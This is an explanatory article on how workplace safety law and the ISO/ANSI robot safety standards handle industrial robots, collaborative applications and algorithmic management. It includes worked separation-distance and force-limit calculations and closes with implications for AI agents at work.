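# How workplace safety regimes have handled robots and algorithmic management, and what that suggests for AI agents at work

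## What does a workplace safety regime ask of an employer who installs a new machine or program?

Occupational safety and health law requires employers to protect people from injuries and illnesses that their work could cause. It developed around mines, mills and factories, and since the 1970s regulators have applied it to industrial robots. For about ten years they have also had to work out how it applies to software that assigns tasks, schedules shifts and measures how fast people work. Employers are now bringing in AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions themselves. The lessons of this history for overseeing agents depend largely on the duties employers already have whenever they install something new.

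### The parts of a safety regime

Most countries' safety regimes have similar parts, which the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, has listed in a treaty. The *Promotional Framework for Occupational Safety and Health Convention* (2006) requires countries that ratify it to have safety laws, an authority responsible for them, a system of inspection, and arrangements for managers and workers to cooperate on prevention. Where appropriate, they must also provide research, training and a means of collecting data on injuries and disease.

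Workplace safety laws include general duties and specific rules. A general duty is a broad obligation to keep workers safe, even from hazards that no specific rule covers. Specific rules prescribe measures for particular equipment or trades. Both bind the duty holder, the person or business with the legal obligation, usually the employer. Consensus standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. Committees of industry members and other experts write them through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

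In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes the federal rules and inspects workplaces, while the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) does research. Employers must report deaths, hospitalisations, amputations and eye losses to OSHA within a day, and OSHA's *Federal Register* index lists a separate information collection on injuries to press operators. In 1984 NIOSH published an alert describing how a robot had pinned a maintenance worker against a steel safety pole, and OSHA's *Robotics* page still directs employers to it. Once an industry knows of such a warning, OSHA can use it in a case against a different employer as evidence that the industry recognises the danger.

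Inspectors cannot secure compliance alone. Bollettino ADAPT's *ILO paper on Effective enforcement of labour standards* (2026) describes them as part of a wider system that includes courts, tribunals, unions and employers' organisations, and lists weak detection, unclear rules and poor complaint systems among the causes of low compliance. Clear rules are not enough either. OSHA has detailed standards on falls from height, yet fall protection was its most frequently cited standard in 2026 for the sixteenth year in a row, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA’s Top 10* (2026).

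### Hazard, risk and a guarded press

In a metal-stamping press, a ram comes down on a shaped die and punches a part out of sheet metal. The moving ram is a hazard, meaning something that could cause harm. Risk combines how likely the hazard is to cause harm with how bad the harm would be. A press in a locked, empty room is the same hazard as a press with an operator in front of it, but the risk in the empty room is close to zero.

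Risk assessment means finding the hazards in a job, judging how likely and how severe the harm is, and choosing controls. *Reasonably practicable*, guidance from SafeWork NSW, the safety regulator in New South Wales, Australia, describes a fictional company whose workers change a press's heavy, hard-to-reach dies by hand between production runs. The company consults those workers and finds that the press can crush or amputate, and that handling the dies can injure muscles, tendons, nerves or joints. It judges that both harms are at least moderately likely if it does nothing.

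The company then has to choose among controls, for which safety law has a settled order of preference. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* lists them, from most to least preferred, as elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. Giving up stamping would eliminate the hazard, but the company cannot do its work without it. Substituting a newer press that needs no manual die changes would remove the lifting. Guards and lifting aids fitted to the old press would be engineering controls, and training and written procedures would be administrative ones. Gloves are personal protective equipment and would give little protection against a ram. More reliable controls come first, since a fixed guard works just as well when the operator is tired or in a hurry. The company buys the new press, which costs more than guarding the old one, and reviews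 the result with its workers after a month.

Specific rules settle some of these choices in advance. OSHA's binding standard for mechanical power presses requires that a two-hand trip, one of the devices it covers, start the press only when the operator uses both hands on the controls at once, so neither hand can be under the ram when the press starts.

A press can meet the safety standard and still injure someone. An OSHA bulletin describes an amputation on a 60-ton press that had two-hand controls and a presence-sensing device, which detects a hand or body near the die. The controls stood 22 inches away, far enough to meet the standard's safety distance. OSHA had earlier tried a strict rule that required employers to keep operators' hands out of the die area entirely. According to Oregon OSHA's *Mechanical Power Presses*, OSHA dropped the requirement in December 1974, keeping it as a goal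 for industry, because it had not made the work hazard-free, redundant guards had added little safety, and there were doubts that it was technically and economically feasible.

### The general duty clause in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to comply with OSHA's standards. Its general duty clause also requires them to remove "recognized hazards" that are killing or seriously injuring their employees, or probably will. OSHA (2003) explained in a letter that it uses the clause only where no standard applies to the hazard. For example, the forklift standard does not cover seat belts, so OSHA can use the clause against an employer who ignores the danger of a forklift tipping over.

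Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* notes that OSHA enforces the clause and the standards in the same way, through complaints, inspections and citations. In either case the agency must prove the violation by a preponderance of the evidence, and the employer must have known of it or been in a position to know. For the general duty clause, OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, the agency's instructions to its inspectors, sets out four elements:

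1. The employer failed to keep the workplace free of a hazard, and its own employees were exposed to that hazard.
2. The hazard was a recognised one.
3. The actual or likely result was death or serious physical harm.
4. A feasible and useful method existed to correct the hazard.

The requirement that a hazard be recognized makes it hard for OSHA to act on new hazards that nobody has yet documented, even when they are real. OSHA can prove recognition by showing that the employer knew of the hazard, using its memos, near misses, injury records or repeated staff complaints. It can also show that the employer's industry knew, using expert statements, manufacturers' warnings or studies. Knowledge in another industry is generally not enough, and inspectors may appeal to common sense only in flagrant cases.

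If an industry took part in the committee that drafted a consensus standard, OSHA can treat that participation as proof that the industry recognised the hazard. It can also use the standard as evidence that a remedy is feasible. But OSHA cannot cite an employer simply for departing from a consensus standard unless it has written that standard into its own rules, as it did with a 1969 ANSI standard on vehicle-mounted work platforms. Even then, only the standard's mandatory provisions bind employers.

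The requirement of serious harm is broader than it sounds, since the manual's list includes sprains, strains and musculoskeletal disorders as well as amputations. However, OSHA needs expert testimony when harm takes years to appear, and the manual names no psychological illnesses, though its list is open-ended. The cited employer's own employees must also face the hazard, so a vendor whose scheduling program overworks another company's staff would normally fall outside the clause.

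OSHA must identify a workable remedy but cannot require the employer to use it. In an example from OSHA's manual, workers sanding metal throw sparks near magnesium dust. The citation should name the sparks near the dust as the hazard, not the lack of ventilation, because the employer may remove the danger by any effective means.

In July 2025 OSHA proposed narrowing the General Duty Clause for "inherently risky" activities (Federal Register, 2025). Haynes Boone's *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (2026) describes the proposal as covering activities integral to professional or performance-based occupations, so it would change little for ordinary factories and warehouses. The apparent general fall in enforcement, which is the law firm's larger concern, would affect them more.

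### The EU Framework Directive

European law gives employers a broader duty. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989), known as the Framework Directive, requires them to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work", even if their industry has not recognised the hazard or the likely harm is not serious. The exact wording of the duty varies from country to country because, as EU-OSHA's online encyclopedia OSHwiki explains, a directive binds governments, which must write its principles into national law.

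The directive's principles of prevention resemble the hierarchy of controls. Employers must avoid risks, evaluate the ones they cannot avoid, combat them at source, replace the dangerous with the less dangerous, and put collective protection ahead of individual protection. They must also adapt work to the individual, in particular to alleviate monotonous work and "work at a predetermined work-rate". The drafters were presumably thinking of assembly lines in 1989, but the words also fit a program that sets the pace of work.

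An employer who introduces new technology must have an assessment of the risks, consult workers or their representatives on planning and introducing it, and train each affected worker at no cost to the worker. Hiring an outside safety consultant does not relieve the employer of responsibility. Workers' representatives may propose their own measures, appeal to the safety authority if they find the precautions inadequate, and give inspectors their observations during a visit. An employer who skips the assessment or the consultation is in breach even if no one has been hurt. The American general duty clause has no equivalent requirement.

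### "So far as is reasonably practicable" in Britain and Australia

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every British employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". The European Commission thought that this qualification diluted the Framework Directive, and took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice. In *Commission of the European Communities v. United Kingdom* (2007), the court held that the Commission had not proved its case, because the directive does not require employers to be liable regardless of how careful they were.

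The meaning of the British phrase goes back to *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a mine. An employer weighs a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave a measure out only by showing that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote for its own staff, gives two extreme examples. It would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to spare five people bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150. Between these extremes, the law can require a measure that costs more than its benefits are worth. HSE concedes that there is no formula, and that some accidents will happen even where an employer has done everything the law requires.

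Inspectors usually compare what an employer does with established good practice, but a new technology may have none. HSE then starts from whatever good practice does apply, asks what more would reduce the risk, and presumes the employer will do it. In the United States, novelty weakens the regulator's case because it is harder to prove that a hazard is recognized, while in Britain it gives the employer more to think through. The separate British duty to carry out a risk assessment comes from regulations of 1999, as SDS Manager's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act (HSWA) 1974 Overview* notes. Employers with five or more staff must write down the significant findings.

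Australia's model safety laws, dating from 2011, spell the test out. A duty holder must weigh:

- the likelihood of the hazard or risk occurring
- the degree of harm that might result
- what it knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and the ways of reducing it
- whether suitable controls are available
- the cost of those controls, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk

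A business may weigh the cost of a control only after considering the other factors. SafeWork NSW adds that ability to pay is irrelevant, so a firm that cannot afford a proportionate control should not carry on the activity. The duty falls on any "person conducting a business or undertaking", a wider class than employers, and no one can contract out of it. Approved codes of practice carry more weight in New South Wales than consensus standards do in the United States, because a duty holder must follow the code or achieve an equal or higher standard by other means.

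### Robots, management software and AI agents

An industrial robot is a reprogrammable machine, typically a jointed arm, that moves tools or parts under automatic control. Factories traditionally used fences to keep people away from robots, much as a guard keeps hands out of a press. A collaborative application is a robot task designed so that a person may share the robot's workspace while it operates. ISO's 2025 robot standard also uses "collaborative" to describe the task rather than the arm. A "cobot" is a robot sold for such tasks, but an arm that is harmless with a soft gripper may be dangerous when it holds a blade.

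Algorithmic management means using software, with or without AI, to assign, schedule, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. *Towards AI-based and algorithmic worker management systems*, from EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, distinguishes automated systems, which make decisions without human supervision, from semi-automated ones, which inform a person who decides. Much of this software uses only fixed rules. For example, a warehouse program without AI can send the next order to the nearest free worker and flag anyone who picks fewer than a set number of items an hour.

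Such software was common before AI agents were. EU-OSHA reports that 13% of European enterprises used digital systems to determine the pace of work in 2019, and that digital technologies determined the speed of work for 52% of workers in a 2022 survey. The gap between these figures does not measure growth, because the first counts enterprises and the second counts workers. Both figures cover digital technology in general, so they don't show how much of it involved AI.

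An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions with software tools or machines. Algorithmic management is the use of software to manage people, whether or not that software is an agent. An agent that draws up the weekly roster is doing algorithmic management, but one that answers customers' emails is not. The warehouse program manages people but is not an agent.

Risk assessment is harder for an AI agent than for a fixed quota. A safety officer can read a quota and ask whether people can keep it up for a whole shift, but an agent may take different steps each time it runs, so its instructions are a poor guide to what it will do. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, holds that employers can manage the risks of AI with the same process as any other hazard: identify it, assess it, control it, and review the controls. New South Wales has gone further and amended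 its work health and safety Act to name systems that allocate work. Safe Work Australia also requires a review before any change, such as a software update, that is likely to bring risks the existing controls may not handle. Unlike a press, which changes when its owner modifies it, an agent can change when its supplier updates the underlying model. An employer who isn't told about the update cannot review the controls beforehand.

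## How do the safety standards let a person work beside a robot?

A robot arm can crush someone just as a press can, but it reaches much further, and its path changes whenever someone reprograms it. Traditionally, a fence therefore enclosed the whole area the arm could reach. Current standards also let a person work inside that area if the robot stands still, moves only when the person guides it by hand, keeps far enough away to stop before contact, or moves too gently to injure anyone it touches. Meeting either of the last two conditions requires separate calculations for each robot and job.

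### From fences to shared space

In January 1979, a robot at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, struck and killed Robert Williams, who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch castings. Most histories count this as the first robot fatality, but CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985) called a die-casting death in July 1984 the first documented case in the United States. NIOSH, which is part of the CDC, had either not heard of Williams's death or not counted it.

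In the 1984 accident, a fence failed to keep a worker away from a robot. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984) describes the victim as an operator with fifteen years in die-casting who had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. He apparently got past a safety rail that enclosed two sides of the robot's working area, presumably to clear scrap metal from the floor. An interlock would stop the robot if the gate in the rail opened, but no sensor would detect someone who went over or around the rail. The back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole, in a spot he seems to have thought safe because the arm did not work there.

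NIOSH recommended barriers with interlocked gates, backed up by motion sensors, light curtains or floor sensors. It also said operators should "never be in reach of the robot while it is operating".

That advice ruled out jobs in which a person and a robot handle the same part. It also made automation expensive for small manufacturers, who change products often and cannot rebuild a fenced cell each time. Robot makers responded with lighter arms that have rounded edges and built-in sensors. By 2015 NIOSH's position had shifted. CDC's *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker* says that isolating workers can no longer be the main protection around professional service robots, which share the workers' space. According to OSHwiki, 10% of respondents in European industry reported using cobots at their workplace in 2024.

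ISO 10218-1, the international standard for industrial robots, first appeared in 2006, according to van der Hoeven's *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (2025). The 2011 edition had two parts. Part 1 covered the robot itself and mainly concerned manufacturers. Part 2 covered integration, which means combining a robot with a gripper or other tool, the parts it handles and the machinery around it. In 2016 ISO added a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which gave methods and numerical limits for people and robots sharing a workspace.

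ISO replaced both parts in February 2025 and moved most of the specification into them. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, expects the 2011 edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027. She led the working group that wrote the new text and is the compliance officer of Universal Robots, which makes cobots. Most of the group's 160 members come from industry.

The United States adopted both parts as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026) says Parts 1 and 2 were approved on 21 August 2025 and a third part on 7 October. Part 3 is the most relevant to employers because it covers the use of robot cells, which the ISO text leaves out. The American text is a voluntary consensus standard, but the international one carries more weight in the EU. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports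 that the European Commission listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. Authorities therefore presume that manufacturers who follow them meet the Machinery Directive requirements they cover.

### Monitored stop and hand guiding

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the four methods in the 2016 specification: safety-rated monitored stop, hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting.

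A monitored stop suits work in which the person and the robot take turns. The robot runs at full speed while it is alone. When a sensor detects someone approaching, the robot stops before that person can reach it, but its motors stay powered. A safety circuit then checks that the arm stays still and cuts the power if it moves. After the person loads a part and steps away, the robot resumes without anyone restarting it.

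Hand guiding lets a person move the robot's arm directly, for example to position a heavy component it is carrying. The robot stands still while the person walks up and takes hold of a guiding device near the tool. The device has a three-position switch, and the arm moves only while the person holds the switch in the middle position. The arm stops if they let go or squeeze hard, since a frightened person may do either. After the person releases the device, the robot stays still until they have left.

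The 2025 text keeps hand guiding as a collaborative method but no longer counts the monitored stop as one. *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, an article about the final drafts by Germany's commission for safety and standardisation (KAN), explains that many fenced robots also need a monitored stop, to prevent an unexpected start while someone is inside. The standard therefore keeps it as a general function, now called "monitored standstill". A3 (2025), the American automation trade association, lists this change among the main revisions. Three collaborative methods remain, and an integrator can combine them in one cell.

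### Speed and separation monitoring

Speed and separation monitoring lets the robot move while a person is nearby, as long as it can always stop before contact. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj et al., 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a laser scanner monitors two zones around the robot. The robot runs at normal speed while both are empty, slows steadily as someone crosses the outer zone, and stops if they enter the inner one.

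The edge of the inner zone has to lie at least this far from the robot:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake.
- S_s is the robot's braking distance.
- C is an intrusion allowance, for how far a hand or arm can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it.
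- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

The method assumes the person walks straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second unless a sensor measures their actual speed. The other values depend on the equipment. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, and an allowance of 0.25 metres for a medium-sized arm. Suppose the sensor can misplace the person by 5 centimetres and the robot's position is uncertain by 1 centimetre.

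A robot moving at 1 metre a second then needs 0.4 seconds to brake. During the reaction and braking times, 0.55 seconds in all, the person walks 0.88 metres. The robot travels 0.15 metres before braking and 0.20 metres while braking. The allowance and the two uncertainties bring the total to 1.54 metres.

| Robot speed | S_h | S_r | S_s | C + Z_d + Z_r | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
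| 0.25 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.04 m | 0.01 m | 0.31 m | 0.76 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.88 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 0.31 m | 1.54 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.52 m | 0.30 m | 0.80 m | 0.31 m | 2.93 m |

At every speed in the table, the person's own walking accounts for more than half of the distance. Quicker sensors or stronger brakes shorten both the robot's travel and the time in which the person keeps walking. The calculation assumes that the person moves at 1.6 metres a second, but someone who runs or falls towards the arm can move faster.

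A larger zone lets the robot run faster, but people also walk through it more often on their way elsewhere, and the robot stops each time. Bajrami and colleagues point out that the best size for production depends on how often people pass by, which is unknown when the cell is commissioned.

In the 2025 edition, the annex on this distance is normative, meaning that anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply it. The annex with the limits for contact with the body is only informative.

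### Power and force limiting

Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch a person but caps the force and pressure of the contact. Most cobots that work without a fence use this method. The integrator identifies the body parts the robot could hit, looks up the limits for each, and works out how fast the robot can move without exceeding them.

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that the specification treats the robot and the body part as two masses connected by a spring, which represents soft tissue. When the robot hits, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, at which point the tissue has absorbed the most energy and is under the greatest force.

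In one of their examples, a robot with an effective mass of 3 kilograms hits a stationary 1-kilogram body part at 1 metre a second. Momentum is conserved, so at greatest compression both move at 0.75 metres a second. The robot began with 1.5 joules of kinetic energy, and the combined kinetic energy of the two masses is now 1.125 joules. The other 0.375 joules is in the tissue.

In general the tissue absorbs ½μv², where v is the speed of the robot relative to the person and μ is the reduced mass of the pair:

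μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

Here m_H is the effective mass of the body part and m_R that of the robot. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds F²/2k of energy. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the speed gives the limit:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

ISO/TS 15066 estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load. The robot in *Safe physical HRI* (2019) has 23.9 kilograms of moving parts and no load, so its effective mass, m_R, is 11.95 kilograms. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce the specification's values for the body. The chest has a force limit of 140 newtons (roughly the weight of 14 kilograms), a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. *Safe physical HRI* uses the same stiffness and mass. The hand has the same force limit as the chest, but it is stiffer, at 75 newtons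 per millimetre, and has an effective mass of only 0.6 kilograms.

The 140-newton limit applies to sustained ("quasi-static") contact, such as clamping. The specification allows at least twice that force for "transient" contact, which lasts under half a second. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the same limits for the hand, 280 newtons for the first half-second and 140 after that.

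For the chest, the reduced mass is 1 / (1/40 + 1/11.95), or 9.2 kilograms. The square root of 9.2 × 25,000 is about 480, and 280 divided by 480 gives a top speed of 0.58 metres a second. For a hand that is free to move, the reduced mass is 0.57 kilograms and the top speed is 1.35 metres a second.

| Contact | Top speed at 280 N (brief) | Top speed at 140 N (sustained) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 0.58 m/s | 0.29 m/s |
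| Hand, free to move | 1.35 m/s | 0.68 m/s |
| Hand resting on a table | 0.30 m/s | 0.15 m/s |

A free hand can tolerate a faster robot than the chest can because the blow pushes the hand away. A hand resting on a table can't be pushed away, so *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) treats it as immovable. This makes the reduced mass equal to the robot's full 11.95 kilograms and lowers the permitted speed by more than three-quarters. If the robot also traps the hand, the lower force limit applies, which cuts the permitted speed by another half.

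The speed limit also depends on the load and the tool. If the same robot picks up a 5-kilogram part, its limit for contact with the chest falls from 0.58 to 0.51 metres a second. The pressure limit can require a lower speed than the force limit does. *Safe physical HRI* uses a limit of 240 newtons per square centimetre for brief pressure on the chest and a contact area of one square centimetre, and calculates a maximum speed of 0.50 metres a second. If the tool had an edge that touched only a fifth of a square centimetre, the same calculation would allow 0.10.

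### Where the body limits come from

The specification's limits are based on two lines of research. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 points of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. Earlier recommendations from Germany's statutory accident insurers drew on other measurements and on criteria for a low risk of minor injury. Both concern slow, sustained pressure. The limits for brief contact are multiples of those results, consistent with other biomechanical evidence that tissue tolerates a short blow better than sustained pressure.

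Basing the limits on pain gives a margin of safety, because people generally feel pain well before they are injured. A collision within the limits can still hurt, though. According to *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, ISO/TS 15066 uses the third quartile of measured pain thresholds as the representative value, so about three-quarters of the people tested would feel some pain at the limit. In the study's own tests on volunteers, pain began below the specification's limits, and the most that people could bear was above them. Very few of those who reached their maximum had even minor bruises.

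The table gives a limit for every body region, but Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, call most of these limits preliminary because they rest on unverified data from a literature survey. To obtain limits based directly on experiments, they subjected 112 people to impacts and pinching from blunt and semi-sharp surfaces.

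*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a 2024 trial, identifies two further gaps in the literature, which covers about 29 small spots on the body and mostly concerns pinching or clamping. The trial tested impacts, but its budget limited it to two body locations and two contact surfaces.

Despite these criticisms, Zanella and colleagues find that the 2025 edition adopted the specification's methods for brief and sustained contact unchanged. The limits are best read as a reasonable estimate of where pain begins in a healthy working adult. They are weaker evidence of how a fast blow affects someone, and weaker still for workers who are frail or already injured.

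### What changed in 2025

The new edition splits robots into two classes. A Class I robot has moving parts of 10 kilograms or less, a top speed of 250 millimetres a second or less, and a maximum force of 50 newtons or less (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025, *New standards for industrial robots*). It must meet all three limits through its physical capability, so a stronger robot that software holds below them is still in Class II. Class II includes the great majority of industrial robots.

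The force threshold comes from the Mainz study, in which 50 newtons was below the onset of pain at every point tested. Ferraro and colleagues found that the annex gives two minimum contact areas for the test method, half a square centimetre in one passage and one square centimetre in a table, so the resulting pressure differs by a factor of two depending on which is used.

The robot's class determines how reliable its safety functions must be. These are functions a person's safety depends on, such as a protective stop or a speed limit. A related standard, ISO 13849-1, grades their reliability from performance level a, the lowest, to e. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d for safety functions, along with circuitry that keeps working after any single fault. For Class II robots, the new edition requires manufacturers either to meet level d or to show that dangerous failures occur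 less than 4.43 times in ten million hours of operation. Class I robots need only level b, which a single circuit with no self-checking can reach.

The lower requirement may save a manufacturer money but make more work for the integrator. Suppose a Class I robot with a level b stop carries a gripper with a level c stop. If a protective stop depends on both, the combination can generally reach only level b, because it is no more reliable than its weaker part. An integrator who needs level d for a dangerous tool must add a separate safety function or ask for a higher-rated robot. Ferraro and colleagues note that the standard does not identify which Class I robots would suit such work.

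Nelson Shea counts more than 20 required safety functions in the new Part 1, up from a few in 2011, and says every robot manufacturer has gaps to fill. Part 2 assigns each function a default level. The emergency stop defaults to level c and the protective stop to level d, presumably because the emergency stop is a backup that works only if someone presses it. Integrators can accept these defaults or justify a different level through a more detailed risk assessment. Previously, a low-risk job often had to meet the same fixed requirement as a dangerous one.

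The cybersecurity requirements are also new. In a collaborative cell, the speed limit or the size of a protective zone may be a software setting, so an intruder could disable the protection by changing it, without touching the machine. KAN explains that the manufacturer or integrator must take protective measures where unauthorised access could create a safety risk. For the safety-related parts of the control system, the drafts generally assumed Security Level 2 of IEC 62443, a separate series of industrial security standards.

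### The application and the robot

ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" from both parts of its robot safety standard. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) says that "only the application can be developed, verified and validated as a collaborative application". *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) defines the application to include the robot system, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery.

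The contact calculation depends on details the manufacturer doesn't have. It knows the mass of the arm, but not what the arm will carry, how sharp the tool will be, or whether a worker will rest a hand on the table beneath it. Each of these can change the safe speed by more than the choice of robot does. Zanella and colleagues warn that buyers who believe a cobot is safe by design may fail to protect people properly. KAN reports that, according to experts, there is no such thing as a collaborative robot or a collaborative speed.

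European law makes a similar distinction. A robot on its own is "partly completed machinery", and only the finished combination can carry the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. ISO does not certify anything. The integrator has to verify and validate the application, and an employer who buys an arm and sets it up without outside help is doing the integrator's job. Nelson Shea says many such employers do not realise that Part 2 applies to them. Part 2 also requires the integrator to supply an instruction handbook describing the cell's intended use and limits.

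Because the assessment covers the whole application, a change to any part of it can undo the result. Part 2 says that the risk varies with the robot, its safety functions, the integration, the programs, the use and the maintenance. Part 1 requires manufacturers to say which tests are necessary after someone changes a component or adds hardware or software that can affect safety. In practice the following changes call for a new look at the risk assessment:

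| Change | What it can alter |
|---|---|
| Tool or workpiece | The mass in the contact formula, the contact area and so the pressure, and new hazards such as a blade or hot metal |
| Program | The arm's speed and path, which parts of the body it could hit, and where it could trap a hand |
| Layout | Where people approach from, what the sensors can see, and whether a fixed object creates a trap like the pole in the 1984 accident |
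| Component, software or safety setting | Reaction time, braking distance and the reliability of the stop |

A small edit to a program can nearly halve a robot's speed limit, even when the robot and its tool stay the same. If an arm that used to pass a worker at chest height now descends towards a table where the worker's hands rest, the limit for brief contact in the example above falls from 0.58 to 0.30 metres a second.

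### Complaints about measurement and speed

Integrators say the standards make shared work slow to set up and run. Bajrami and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of German integrators in which 75% said safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, with ISO/TS 15066 named most often. Of the implementation problems reported, 43.8% related directly to the risk assessment, which respondents found time-consuming and largely subjective. Integrators sell robot installations, so they have an interest in lighter rules. *LiHRA* (Plahl, Katranis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a robotics company and the University of Stuttgart, also describes the recommended assessments as manual and often subjective.

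The formula only estimates a safe speed. An integrator usually has to confirm the estimate by running the robot into an instrument that imitates the stiffness of the body part, at each place where contact could occur. If the tool changes, the integrator may have to measure again.

People can also disagree about what kind of contact has been measured. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, found that the specification's definitions of contact contradict one another. They used four commercial robots to assess the same collision scenario under the different readings, and concluded that users could apply the specification incorrectly. For a hand lying on a table, choosing between the brief and sustained contact limits changes the permitted speed by a factor of two. Kirschner and colleagues proposed a decision tree and maps of measured collision forces to remove the ambiguity.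 The 2025 edition has an informative annex on validating power and force limiting, which guides integrators but does not bind them.

The complaint about speed is also valid. A robot that might hit someone's chest moves at 0.58 metres a second, little more than a third of the walking speed that the separation formula assumes. It has to move this slowly partly because contact is allowed at all, and partly because the calculation is simplified. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi note that taking half of the robot's moving mass tends to overstate its effective mass, which varies with the arm's posture and direction of movement. They designed a controller that makes the arm behave as though it were lighter. In simulations of two arms, this allowed faster movement within the same force limits.

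Others defend the standards by arguing that the robot only needs to be slow when someone is near. A cell can run it fast the rest of the time and slow it to a speed at which contact is safe as someone approaches. *Safe physical HRI* combines the two methods in this way. Its robot may run at full speed while the person is at least 0.73 metres away. If the person comes closer, the robot slows down but does not have to stop.

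### Building the limits into the controller

Robot controllers can also enforce the limits continuously while they plan each movement. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) presents a framework that enforces the limit on how much energy a body part may absorb on contact. In 2026, Parma and colleagues did the same for the distance between the person and the robot. Their controller recalculates 500 times a second how close the two would come if the robot began to brake, and it rejects any movement that would bring them too close. It also takes the person's measured acceleration into account, whereas ordinary monitoring assumes that the person keeps walking at a constant speed.

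In a simulation of 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours, a robot with conventional monitoring completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task because it kept stopping. With the same recorded human movements, the new controller completed 789 laps and reached 93% of the points on its path. A looser version completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of the points. It also swung into the operator's space to avoid collisions, which could confuse the operator.

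The paper concludes that the method mathematically guarantees safety, but in its own trial on a real arm, the robot was sometimes still moving towards the person after the predicted gap had fallen below the minimum, because it couldn't reverse instantly. A larger allowance would reduce the problem but give up some of the speed gained. The calculation also failed to finish in time in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second, and the robot then repeated its previous command. A delay of two thousandths of a second is rarely dangerous, but a controller that replaces a safety function would have to meet the reliability requirements for one, and a fast simulation doesn't show that it does.

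Bajrami and colleagues took a more cautious approach, using cameras to record where people stood in two working cells at two companies over several shifts. Software then proposed a better size for the protective zone, and a safety engineer reviewed the proposal before it was applied. The cameras did not control the robot, so a software error could lead to a bad recommendation but could not switch off a protection. In one cell the safety distance fell from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, and productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. That is far less than the simulated gains, and two cells are too few to generalise from, but the result came from ordinary production.

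The companies accepted the cameras only because the cameras were not part of the safety system. The companies were still reluctant to alter a cell that had passed its acceptance tests, because any modification meant another risk assessment. In the German survey, only 32% of integrators thought it worthwhile to reassess a working collaborative cell using data. Bajrami and colleagues concluded that such a tool would be most useful at the planning stage, before the first assessment. The requirement to reassess protects workers from careless changes, but it also discourages employers from improving a cell once it is running.

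## What rules apply when a machine drives itself or changes its own behaviour?

The calculations in the robot standards assume that someone has fixed where the robot stands, what it holds and which path it follows. But a driverless truck's surroundings change as it moves, and a machine that keeps learning may change its own path without anyone editing a program. Nobody can assess every such situation beforehand, so regulators have had to impose other conditions.

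### What a fixed cell takes for granted

*ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three traditional protections, apart from fences, for robots that work in places where people live. The motors were slow and weak, engineers programmed each movement to avoid contact, and the tasks were simple and involved few tools. AI models that turn camera images and spoken instructions into movement undermine the last two, because the robot works out its own path and its task may involve a tool such as a knife.

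When a robot follows a programmed path, the integrator can measure where the arm could trap a hand and calculate from the force limits how fast it may move there. If the controller generates a new path each time, the integrator must either assume the worst case everywhere or add an independent system that limits the robot regardless of the controller's output.

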